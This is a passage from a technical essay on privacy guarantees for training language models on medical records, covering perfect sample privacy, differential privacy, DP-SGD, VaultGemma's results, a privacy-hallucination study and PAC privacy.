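With 100 fair bits, the hospital needs to withhold at most 6.7 of the 100 bits. The withheld share is even smaller for text. If each of the 378,035 family-practice notes had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the hospital would need to withhold at most 1,680 bits from the entire collection, slightly more than the 1,661 bits needed to encode any single note of this length.

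An output that is independent of each record can still carry any amount of information about a pair of continuous measurements, such as two patients' viral loads. The hospital can divide each range into K equally likely intervals, number them, add the two patients' interval numbers and publish the remainder after division by K. The remainder carries log₂ K bits of information about the pair, and the hospital can make K as large as it likes.

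This kind of privacy allows a hospital to publish nearly everything in its files. The theorem measures utility as information about the data set, so a high score means that an observer has ruled out almost all possible data sets. In the 100-bit example, at most 101 of about 10³⁰ candidates remain. Each patient's privacy depends on the observer being unable to tell which of those candidates is the real one.

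### One known record can reveal the rest

Take four patients whose records are independent fair bits. The hospital releases the three XORs of neighbouring records:

R = (X₁⊕X₂, X₂⊕X₃, X₃⊕X₄)

If the data set is 0110, the release is (1, 0, 1). The only other data set that gives this release is 1001, in which every bit is reversed. The two data sets are equally likely, so each patient's bit is still 0 or 1 with probability one half. The release carries three of the data set's four bits of information. No release with perfect sample privacy can carry more, because it must hide at least the entropy of one record.

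An observer who knows that the first patient's bit is 0 can rule out 1001, so the other three bits must be 1, 1 and 0. In symbols, I(X₂,X₃,X₄;R) = 2 bits for an observer who doesn't know the first record, and I(X₂,X₃,X₄;R|X₁) = 3 bits for one who does. With a chain of a million patients, each patient could likewise use the output and their own record to work out everyone else's.

This is the same problem as the reused key in the section on Shannon. The three XORs reveal exactly as much as four ciphertexts made with the same random key bit, and anyone who knows one of the messages can work out the key.

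A learning algorithm can have the same weakness. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, construct one that trains on n long strings of bits. It outputs a list that sorts all possible strings into groups of n. One group is the training set, and the algorithm forms the others at random. Every string belongs to some group, so the list reveals nothing about any one training example. But anyone who knows one training example can find the other n − 1 in its group.

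A hospital that ran membership tests on its records one at a time would also find no leak from this construction. Given the list and two strings, only one of which was in the training set, nobody can tell which one it was. But an observer with n such pairs can try every way of picking one string from each pair until the picks form a group in the list. If the strings are long enough, that group is almost certainly the training set.

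The obvious fix is to require the release to be independent of every group of r records, so that an observer who knows r − 1 records still learns nothing about any other. *Perfect Subset Privacy for Data Sharing and Learning* (Raviv and Goldfeld, 2022) extended the definition this way, and *Perfect Subset Privacy in Polynomial Computation via Reed-Muller Information Super-sets* (Deng, Ramkumar and Raviv, 2024) developed the approach for people who store data with a cloud provider.

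In the simplest version, the records are equally likely values in a number system with q elements, where q is at least n. The owner draws r random key values and masks each record by adding a different combination of them. The owner chooses the combinations so that the masks on any r records are independent. An observer who knows r records can subtract them from the release, solve for the key and recover every other record. The XOR chain is equivalent to this scheme with bits and r = 1.

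Under this condition the release carries at most (n − r) log₂ q bits. A hospital with 1,000 patients could protect against an observer who knew ten of the records by choosing r = 11, and would give up little by this measure. To protect against an observer who knew all but one of the records, it would need r = n, and the release would carry no information.

### Building the release

The XOR chain also requires the bits to be fair. Suppose that each of the four bits records whether a patient has HIV, that 1% of patients have it, and that the release is (1, 0, 0). The first patient then differs from the other three, so either only the first patient has HIV or only the other three do. The first case is 9,801 times as likely, so the release raises the first patient's chance of having HIV from 1% to 99.99%.

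Rassouli and colleagues suggest randomizing the records first to make them fair. In this example, the hospital would record a 1 for every patient with HIV and, with probability 49.5%, for each remaining patient. Half of the recorded bits would then be ones, and the XOR chain of these bits would satisfy perfect sample privacy.

This version carries about 12% of the information in a large data set. The formula in the paper gives 0.13% because it adds up the information from neighbouring pairs but leaves out what the pairs reveal jointly. This version also reveals less when its privacy fails. An observer who knew that one patient had HIV could work out all the recorded bits, but each other patient's chance of having HIV would change only from 1% to either zero or 2%.

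The optimal release has much higher efficiency in theory, but computing it is infeasible for a real data set. The linear program has to find the corners of a region with roughly one dimension for each possible data set, and 100 patients with one bit each have about 10³⁰ possible data sets. Riedl and Rosas call the exact method "a small-n instrument". An alternative is to solve the problem for each pair of neighbouring records and publish all the results. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of records, but the method assumes that records are independent, and for bits it reaches full efficiency only when they are fair.

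The exact method also needs the joint distribution of W and D. Rassouli and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unknown and leave the effect of estimation errors to later work. In *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025) study such errors for a different measure, the largest factor by which any output can raise the probability of any value of the secret. Suppose the secret has 20 possible values, none of them very rare, and the hospital designs a release to keep this factor below 5 under an estimated distribution. By their formula, about 38,000 samples are enough to keep the true factor below 5.5, with a one in 100,000 chance of failure.

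For a fixed tolerance, the number of samples this guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible values. The joint distribution of 100 patients' records has 10³⁰ possible values, so the guarantee can't be used there. The hospital's entire data set is also only one sample from that distribution, unless we make some assumption about how the records relate to each other.

### Learning a general fact

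So far, utility has meant information about D. The hospital's customers want to learn W, such as how well a treatment works, and here the results are much worse. For any record Xⱼ,

I(W;R) ≤ I(W;R|Xⱼ) ≤ I(W;D|Xⱼ) = I(W;D) − I(W;Xⱼ)

The first step is the argument for the ceiling on utility in the previous section, with Xⱼ as the secret and W as the useful data. The second is the data-processing inequality, and the last uses the fact that D includes Xⱼ. Since this holds for every record, the loss is at least as large as the information in the most informative one:

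I(W;D) − I(W;R) ≥ max over j of I(W;Xⱼ)

Full utility therefore requires that each record by itself give no information about W. This holds when the records are two independent fair bits and W is their XOR, but not for medical records, where each patient who recovers after a treatment is a little evidence that the treatment works.

The actual loss can be much larger than this minimum. In one of Rassouli and colleagues' examples, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and there are two records. The first is equivalent to a test that gives the right value of W two thirds of the time. The second gives the right value half the time and is otherwise blank. Together they carry 0.54 bits about W, and the second alone carries 0.50. The bound allows a release with 0.04 bits, but the best possible release carries only 0.013.

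Adding records does not change the bound, because the bound depends on what a record reveals about W by itself. This holds even with thousands of patients, when the hospital could know W almost exactly and any one record would add almost nothing to what the others had already shown. More records also mean more independence conditions. Rassouli and colleagues give an example in which the amount that a release can convey about W both rises and falls as n increases.

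### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, W, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and each record is one toss. The coin could equally be a treatment that works for either 40% or 60% of patients. A single toss carries only 0.029 bits about W, so the bound would allow a release to convey up to 0.97 bits once there are enough tosses to determine W. But in the limit of many tosses, the release can't convey anything about W.

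To see why, consider what an output r does to the odds for each toss. Before the release, every toss has a 50% chance of having been heads. Perfect sample privacy keeps it at 50% after any output. The expected share of heads in the data is the average of these chances,

E[share of heads | r] = (1/n) Σ P(Xᵢ = heads | r) = 0.5

In a long run of tosses, the share of heads is close to the bias. If the output leaves the observer with a probability b that the bias is 0.6, then the expected share is close to

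0.6b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.4 + 0.2b

This equals 0.5 only when b is one half, the observer's starting belief. An output that raised b to 90% would raise the expected share of heads to 58%, so it would have to change the odds of at least one toss.

With few tosses, the share of heads tends to be further from the bias, so a release can convey a little about W. For three tosses, the best release conveys about 0.00014 of the 0.084 bits that the tosses carry about W.

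Rassouli and colleagues prove a general version for records drawn independently from the same distribution once W is fixed. As n grows, the most that a release can convey about W approaches the most that someone who saw W directly could convey while keeping the release independent of one new record X.

The proof has two main steps. First, enough records determine W, or at least everything about W that affects the records, so having the data is as good as knowing W. Second, a release that is independent of every training record becomes nearly independent of a new record from the same population. The problem is then the one from the previous section, with the new record as the secret and W as the useful data, and the linear-dependence condition there applies to the matrix P(X|W). For the coin, this matrix is

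| | W = 0.4 | W = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tails | 0.6 | 0.4 |

It is invertible, so its columns are linearly independent and the limit is zero.

This coin also satisfies the efficiency theorem. A million tosses have an entropy of about 971,000 bits, and a release with perfect sample privacy can carry all but about 20 of those bits. Yet it reveals almost nothing about which of the two biases the coin has, the one bit a scientist would want.

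### What a model could still learn

The two-bias coin is an extreme case. If the bias could also be 0.5, and the three values were equally likely, the hospital could publish whether the coin was fair. Both answers leave the chance of heads at 50%, because 0.4 and 0.6 average to 0.5. In general, the limit is at least H(W) − log₂ M for records with M possible values, provided different values of W give different distributions of records. A coin with 1,000 equally likely biases has about 10 bits of uncertainty in W, so a release could convey at least about 9 of them.

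But none of those 9 bits would help anyone predict a toss, because every output would have to leave the expected bias essentially unchanged. For example, the hospital could announce that the bias was either 0.3 or 0.7, but couldn't hint at which.

This is a severe problem for a language model, which learns by getting better at predicting text like its training data. If a release is nearly independent of new records from the same population, it can improve predictions of those records only negligibly. The limit theorem requires a finite number of possible records and enough data to estimate their distribution, so it doesn't directly describe a few hundred thousand notes with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible values each. The averaging argument is easier to apply. If R is independent of a patient's note, it is also independent of any property of that note, such as whether the patient took a certain antibiotic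 and recovered. So R can't change the expected share of notes with that property, whatever the size of the data set.

For example, suppose outside doctors expect half of the patients with some infection to recover on the antibiotic, and the hospital's notes show that 80% do. A model that revealed this would change the doctors' odds of recovery for every such patient in the training data, so it would violate perfect sample privacy. To satisfy it, the model's outputs would have to leave the doctors' expected recovery rate in the data at 50%. With thousands of notes, that would also leave their estimate for future patients at about 50%.

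Some useful facts are about relations between records. For example, a hospital might want to reveal whether two patients caught the same strain of an infection without revealing which strain either had. If the strains are equally likely and the patients' records are independent, the answer satisfies perfect sample privacy. But facts of this kind alone probably aren't enough to train a general medical model.

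The definition is arguably too strict about the coin. Publishing the exact bias would give an observer only 0.029 bits about each toss, and just as much about tosses that weren't in the data, so the leak has little to do with whose records the hospital used. The same goes for Mary, whose insurance premiums rose because of a study and would have risen whether or not she took part. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's impossibility argument for databases relies on cases like hers. Perfect sample privacy doesn't distinguish between what R reveals about a patient through W and what it reveals through the patient's own record. A hospital that wants its model to learn W needs a definition that treats the two differently.

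## Differential privacy: limiting the effect of one person's participation

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. This is close to Shannon's condition, with the published statistics in place of the ciphertext. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database can't achieve Dalenius's aim in general. Their proof is the main argument against aiming for absolute secrecy.

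### Why a useful release can always harm someone

In their best-known example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, but would learn little from the clue alone. This is true whether or not Terry Gross's own height is in the database.

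The general proof uses this kind of clue as a cipher. Suppose that outside doctors think a new drug is equally likely to work or not, and that the hospital's model will reveal which. Somebody who knows both the answer and a patient's HIV status tells an insurer that either the drug works or the patient has HIV, but not both. This clue is the XOR of two bits. By itself, it leaves the patient's chance of HIV at 1%, because the unknown fact about the drug hides the diagnosis as a key bit hides a message. Once the insurer learns from the model whether the drug works, it can work out the diagnosis.

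Let S be the HIV status, R the model's answer and Z the clue. Then I(S;R) = 0 and I(S;Z) = 0, but I(S;R,Z) = H(S). The argument therefore also applies to perfect privacy for a named secret. Even if the hospital proved that R is independent of S, the insurer would still learn the diagnosis by combining R with Z.

Dwork and Naor's theorem covers longer secrets and noisy answers. They assume that users can learn a string of useful bits w from the release but can't predict it beforehand. They measure this unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. If the secret has ℓ bits and w has a min-entropy somewhat above 3ℓ, a randomness extractor can turn w into a key of ℓ nearly random bits. The clue is the secret XORed with this key. If the release is noisy, whoever makes the clue can't know which version of w the adversary will see, so the proof uses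 a "fuzzy" extractor, which recovers the same key from any version that is close enough. The adversary obtains the secret with probability close to one, while someone who has only the clue almost never does.

Dwork and Naor call this adversary "arguably contrived". Whoever makes the clue already knows the patient's diagnosis and could have told the insurer directly. But side information can also cause harm without a conspirator. Mary's insurer only needed to know that she smoked. A hospital can't list everything outsiders know about its patients, let alone what they will find out later, so it can't promise to meet Dalenius's aim with a model that teaches its users anything new.

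Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) draw a different lesson from the theorem. In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, they propose to publish facts that the population makes almost certain, such as a national average, and to hide facts that are hard to guess. They limit the factor by which any output can raise an observer's chance of guessing any feature of the data. If the factor is at most 5, an observer who had a 10% chance of guessing a feature can't end up with more than a 50% chance, but one who had a 90% chance may become certain. This does protect against inference, whatever side information the observer has. However, the hospital has to make assumptions about the distribution its data came from, which differential privacy doesn't require.

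### A limit on each person's effect

Dwork responded to the impossibility result by replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one. Terry Gross's height would have been revealed whether or not she was in the database, so she lost nothing by taking part. Differential privacy similarly ensures that taking part makes little difference to any participant, because each output is nearly as likely with their record as without it.

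Formally, a randomized algorithm that turns data D into a release R satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(R ∈ A | D = d) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ A | D = d′) + δ

for every two data sets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for every set A of possible releases. With δ = 0, this is called ε-differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any output by at most about 10%. At ε = 2 it can multiply the probability by 7.4, and at ε = 8 by about 3,000.

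The second parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. Suppose the hospital picked one of its n notes at random and published it in full. Changing one note would alter the probability of any output by at most 1/n, so this would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. For this reason, δ should be well below 1/n.

A simple way to satisfy the definition is to add noise to a count. In the antibiotic example, suppose that 800 of the hospital's 1,000 patients recovered and outside doctors had expected 500. The hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. One patient can change the count by at most one, so changing one patient's record makes no published number more than e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0.1 the noise is typically about 10 recoveries, and the doctors learn that the recovery rate is within a percentage point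 or so of 80%.

Perfect sample privacy would forbid this release. Differential privacy allows it because the doctors' odds for each patient would have changed by almost the same amount without that patient's note. Under this limited guarantee, an observer may still learn something about a patient, even something harmful, but the patient could hardly have prevented it by withholding their note.

The amount of protection depends on ε. If an observer knows every other record and thinks that a patient has a 1% chance of having HIV, a release with δ = 0 can raise this estimate to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 7% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. The same guarantee limits membership inference. If each record has an even chance of being in the training set, an attacker can guess correctly whether it was included at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time on average. This limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 88% at ε = 2. At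 ε = 4 it is 98.2%, as *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) notes.

(These figures assume that the definition covers changing a record. Dwork and Naor count adding or removing one. Replacing a record then takes two steps, and the limit on its effect is 2ε.)

Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* that privacy law should use much the same standard, treating a release as unrelated to a person if it depends at most slightly on that person's data. They add that regulators should judge the process that produced a release, not just the release itself. A program that prints "Alice is tall" whatever data it receives reveals nothing about Alice's record, provided that nobody chose the program after looking at her record. A trained model's parameters are chosen using the training records, so the hospital has to make its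 case about the training procedure.

### Post-processing, composition and groups

A differentially private release stays private after any further computation that doesn't use the original data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this as the post-processing property. It holds because, if a function f turns the weights into an answer, the answer falls in a set A exactly when the weights fall in the set that f maps into A, and the differential privacy inequality already holds for that set of weights.

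As with the data-processing inequality, the hospital can establish privacy for the outputs by proving it for the model's weights, unless the system consults the notes while it answers.

Privacy loss accumulates over several releases from the same data. The simplest rule adds the privacy parameters, so a hospital that retrains its model every month at ε = 0.5 reaches ε = 6 after a year, though more careful accounting often gives a lower total. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, show why the noise has to be generated independently for each release. If one release is a record masked by a random key and the next is the key, each alone is independent of the record, but together they reveal it completely. Adding the parameters is valid if the releases use independent noise, or if each one is private even for someone who has seen the earlier ones.

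The guarantee also weakens for groups of records. If k records change, ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The family-practice data had about 14 notes per patient, so a guarantee of ε = 2 for each note would become ε = 28 for an average patient, and δ would grow by a factor of more than 200 billion, which would make the guarantee practically worthless. The hospital should make the patient the privacy unit, so that a single change covers all of one person's data.

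This weakening for large groups makes the model useful. If the treatment had failed for thousands of patients instead of curing them, the model's answers should be different, and the definition allows this.

### The limit in terms of mutual information

Differential privacy also limits mutual information. Write X₋ᵢ for all the records except Xᵢ. Cuff and Yu prove that an algorithm with ε-differential privacy satisfies

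I(Xᵢ;R | X₋ᵢ) ≤ min{ε, ε²} nats

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The first part of the bound takes only a few lines to prove. Fix the other records. The leakage is then the average of

ln [ P(r | xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) / P(r | x₋ᵢ) ]

The denominator is the average of P(r | x′, x₋ᵢ) over all values x′ that the remaining record might have. By the definition, each of these probabilities is at least e^(−ε) times the numerator, so their average is too, and the logarithm of the ratio can't exceed ε. The ε² bound, which is lower when ε is below 1, holds because the positive and negative logarithms largely cancel when averaged.

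The proof didn't use the probability of any value of the record, so the bound holds for every prior, as Shannon's condition does. This is possible because the bound conditions on the other records. Once they are fixed, only Xᵢ can still affect the distribution of R, and the algorithm determines how much. Without conditioning, I(Xᵢ;R) also depends on how a patient's record is related to everyone else's, which the algorithm's designer can't control. If the records are independent, I(Xᵢ;R) is never larger than the conditional mutual information, but if they are related, it can be much larger.

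Conditioning also separates what the release reveals about a patient through the general fact W from what it reveals through the patient's own record. If somebody tosses the coin whose bias is either 0.4 or 0.6 10,000 times and publishes the number of heads with Laplace noise at ε = 0.01, the noise is typically about 100 heads. The expected counts under the two biases are 2,000 apart, so a reader who picks the bias with the expected count nearer to the published number is wrong about once in 40,000 times.

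Someone who knew none of the tosses learns roughly 0.029 bits about each toss from this release, about as much as they would from the exact bias. Someone who knew the other 9,999 tosses already knew the bias and learns at most 0.00014 bits about the last one. Only the second figure measures the effect of including that toss.

The XOR chain protects a record only from observers who know none of the other records. It violates ε-differential privacy for every finite ε, because flipping one bit always changes the output.

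### Exactly zero

Perfect privacy in this framework would mean ε = 0 and δ = 0. The release R would then have the same distribution for any two data sets that differ in one record. Changing one record at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so R would have the same distribution for all of them. R would therefore be independent of the whole data set D, and the model would learn nothing from the notes.

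The smallest useful ε can nevertheless be tiny. By the rule for groups, n records together can convey at most min{nε, (nε)²} nats. A release that conveys one full bit about W therefore needs an ε of at least 0.83/n, or about two millionths for the 378,035 family-practice notes. This is only a lower limit, and real algorithms need more. But it shows why differential privacy works best for broad facts and large data sets. (If the hospital instead required closeness between every pair of data sets, a condition called free-lunch privacy, the whole release could carry at most ε nats however many patients it had.)

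In the other direction, Cuff and Yu prove that if I(Xᵢ;R | X₋ᵢ) is at most ε nats for every record and every prior, then changing one record alters the probability of any set of outputs by at most √(2ε). So the mutual-information condition is at least as strong as (ε, δ)-differential privacy. It is weaker than ε-differential privacy because mutual information is an average, which can be small even if a rare output reveals everything.

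Cuff and Yu call the mutual-information condition and (ε, δ)-differential privacy equivalent if either the records or the outputs have a limited number of possible values, but in practice the conversion is very loose. To guarantee a change of at most 10⁻¹⁰ by this formula, the hospital would have to keep the leakage below 5 × 10⁻²¹ nats. In the other direction, the leakage that a given δ allows depends on how long the records are. A process that publishes a 1,661-bit note with probability 0.001, and otherwise publishes nothing, can leak 1.7 bits on average, and it would leak more with longer notes at the same δ.

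*Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that when δ is above zero, even if it is extremely small, the definition gives no useful limit on the information that a release carries about the whole database. A certificate with δ therefore applies only to one record or a few, and the hospital shouldn't present it as a limit on I(D;R).

The mutual-information version also extends to other secrets. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) bounds the information between a release and a specified secret, given whatever is public. A hospital could use this to protect a diagnosis instead of a whole record, but it would have to build its knowledge of the data into the privacy definition.

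### Adding noise to training

To apply this to a language model, developers change how the weights learn from each record. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of texts, computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights to predict those texts better) and moves the weights a small step. The standard private method, DP-SGD, has two extra steps:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each text and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length. This is called clipping, and it limits how far one text can push the weights.
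2. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise to every weight's adjustment.

An accounting program then calculates ε for the whole run from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that a text is in each batch.

The noise interferes with training because the model has so many weights. The noise vector's length grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping caps the length of the average gradient. Larger batches help by spreading the same noise over more texts. With the settings Google used for its private model VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and batches of about 518,000 texts, the noise vector is about 0.04 times as long as the clipping limit. With the same noise setting but batches of 1,024 texts, it would be about 19 times as long as the limit and would overwhelm the training signal from the texts.

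McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these trade-offs in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, at 18 noise levels and in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They then fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. For a given amount of computing, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one and used larger batches instead. Baseline settings needed 5 to 100 times as much computing to get similar results as well-chosen model sizes, batch sizes and numbers of steps.

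McKenna and colleagues also found that extra computing sometimes brought almost no improvement unless ε or the number of people in the data increased too. This is a problem for a hospital, which can rent more computers but can't easily get more patients. The family practices had 26,948 patients, whereas McKenna and colleagues illustrate their best settings with a data set of 100 million people.

### VaultGemma

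*VaultGemma* (2025) describes the first use of these scaling laws to train a billion-weight model privately from the start. The model was the largest open-weight model of its kind at the time. Google trained it with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as its ordinary Gemma 2 model.

The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence can hold several people's texts or only part of one person's. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Under the group privacy rule, the guarantee for a sequence with seven copies weakens to ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The guarantee is weaker still for someone whose name or medical history appears on many web pages.

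The δ is also less strict than it looks. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. A process that published one training sequence at random would therefore meet the same δ. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, so the actual risk is probably much lower, but the two published numbers alone don't rule out such a failure.

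The guarantee is much stronger against copying than against membership inference. At ε = 2, an attacker could, in the worst case, be right 88% of the time about whether a sequence was in the training data. But suppose a model trained without a certain sequence would have a one in 10³⁰ chance of producing 50 particular tokens from it. Training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in 10³⁰, plus δ. The protections differ because membership is a single bit, which is easy to guess, while a long, unusual passage is so hard to guess that a sevenfold increase in the chance makes little difference.

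The results of Google's memorization test are consistent with this. The researchers took about a million training samples, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near-matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some training text, and VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. The proof is better evidence than the test, because the test can't detect a paraphrased diagnosis and a weaker model might copy less even without differential privacy.

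The model is considerably weaker than its ordinary counterpart, as these scores from the same report show (in percent):

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (completing a passage) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

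GPT-2 is from 2019, and Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The largest relative loss is on trivia, where VaultGemma scores less than a third of what Gemma 3 does. This makes sense because a trivia answer may appear in only a few documents, and the training method treats a rare public fact the same way as a private one.

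### Privacy and hallucination

It would be less of a problem if private models simply knew fewer rare facts and said so. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that they make up false ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and no training data from after 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that were new to the model. They asked each version to write an article from its title, then used another language model to split the result into separate claims and check each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of correct claims:

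| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private and ordinary fine-tuning differ by only a few points, and the difference for AI articles at ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant. But ordinary fine-tuning gained only four or five points. Private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of that gain on the science articles. On the AI articles, it kept about a fifth at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The privacy guarantees are also weak, since each covers only a 512-token sequence and ε = 8 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 3,000.

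Five computer science graduate students then rated claims from 30 of the AI topics. Among the better articles, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims and 43% of the private model's (ε = 16) to be true. They found support in the source article for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The automatic checker's ratings of source support often differed from the students', so the exact scores in the table are uncertain, but the ordinary model scored higher under both methods.

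VaultGemma also did worse than ordinary Gemma models. It got 43.2% of claims right on the AI topics and 39.5% on the science topics, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3. On the science topics, it did no better than GPT-2, which predates all of these articles.

Part of the explanation seems to be that noise makes a model less certain about the next word. The smallest set of tokens covering 90% of the probability was larger in the privately fine-tuned models than in the ordinary one. Some of that probability goes to wrong answers, and the model will sometimes output them.

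Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each one up to 60 times in every pass through the data. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With private training at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions over 15 passes.

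This is probably a limit of the training method more than of the definition. If 60 records contain the same fact, the rule for groups lets them change an output's probability by a factor of e^(60ε), which is no restriction at ε = 13. So differential privacy allowed the model to learn the fact, but the noise obscured it. The experiment used a small, old model and only five facts at each frequency, so a better method or a larger model might need far fewer repetitions.

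### Private fine-tuning

Several projects from 2026 start from an ordinary pretrained model and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a code-completion model. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a way to fine-tune Google's Gemma models with the software used to train VaultGemma, aiming to protect the fine-tuning data from extraction.

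The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model memorized in pretraining. That matters less to the hospital if its notes have never been on the public web. Fine-tuning would then be the first time they were used to train a model, so a guarantee for that stage would cover every note. The model would also keep its general knowledge. When Ramesh and colleagues tested GPT-J on Wikipedia articles from its original training data, private fine-tuning hadn't made it noticeably less accurate.

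The hospital would still have few patients relative to the amount of noise. If it updated all the weights of a billion-weight model, with every patient in each batch and VaultGemma's noise setting, the noise's length would be about 0.7 times the clipping limit, compared with 0.04 for VaultGemma. The hospital would need even more noise, because VaultGemma's guarantee relies on each sequence appearing in only a small share of the batches. Training a small set of added weights, as Ramesh and colleagues did, reduces the total noise, but their results suggest that much of the new knowledge is still lost.

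Some of this noise hides the effect of notes that the hospital will never have. The definition covers every possible pair of data sets, which is why the guarantee needs no prior. It also means that the noise has to hide the effect of the strangest note anyone could write, even if the real notes are mostly routine and push the weights in similar directions.

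## PAC privacy: zero mutual information under a declared prior

Under PAC privacy, the hospital declares a probability distribution over the data sets it might have used, and it only has to hide which one it did use. It doesn't need enough noise to hide the strangest possible note. If every data set in that distribution would produce the same output, the hospital can release that output without noise.

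*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) introduced the framework, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In *PACZero*, Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, and reduced the mutual information between the secret and everything released to exactly zero. Their models scored within 2 points of models trained by the same method without privacy. They believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for language-model fine-tuning. But the guarantee depends on a narrow definition of the secret that excludes the content of the training records.

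### From mutual information to an attacker's success rate

In PAC privacy, the hospital draws a secret S from the declared distribution and releases R. The attacker knows the distribution and the whole procedure, has unlimited computing power, and uses R to guess something about S. A rule fixed in advance determines which guesses count as successes. The release is PAC private under that rule if no attacker's success rate can exceed a stated limit.

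Let p₀ be the best possible success rate without R, and let p be an attacker's success rate with it. If R helps the attacker at all, then

KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ I(S;R)

where KL(p ‖ p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)). This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two rates are equal and increases as they move apart.

The bound follows from comparing the real attack with a hypothetical one in which the attacker receives a release made from a different secret, drawn independently from the same distribution. That release carries no information about S, so the attacker's success rate q is at most p₀. The mutual information I(S;R) is the KL divergence between the distribution of the pair (S, R) in the real case and its distribution in the hypothetical one. The attacker's success depends only on this pair and possibly some independent randomness, so by the data-processing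 inequality, reducing each pair to "success" or "failure" can't increase the divergence. Since q ≤ p₀ ≤ p, it follows that KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ KL(p ‖ q) ≤ I(S;R).

The same budget therefore limits every attack on S, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For membership inference with an even prior, the left side is ln 2 minus the entropy of p in nats, and solving for p gives these limits:

| Guarantee | Highest possible success rate |
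|---|---|
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | 88.1% |
| Mutual information of at most 1/4 nat | about 84% |
| Mutual information of at most 1/128 nat | about 56% |
| Mutual information of zero | 50% |

A budget of 0.33 nats gives the same limit on the attacker's success rate as ε = 2. The limit is lower for harder guesses. For example, if the attacker has to pick the right answer out of 128 equally likely ones, a budget of 0.25 nats allows a success rate of at most about 13%.

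A small PAC privacy budget, like other bounds on average leakage, still allows rare disclosures. With a budget of 1/128 nat, a system could reveal in 1.1% of runs whether a particular record was in the training set.

### Setting the noise

Suppose the output is a single number whose variance across the possible secrets is v. If the hospital adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², the output reveals at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) nats about the secret. Noise with variance v/(2B) therefore keeps the leakage below a budget of B nats. The hospital can estimate v by running its program on many data sets drawn from the declared distribution. It doesn't need to work out the largest effect any single record could have, which is very hard for a neural network.

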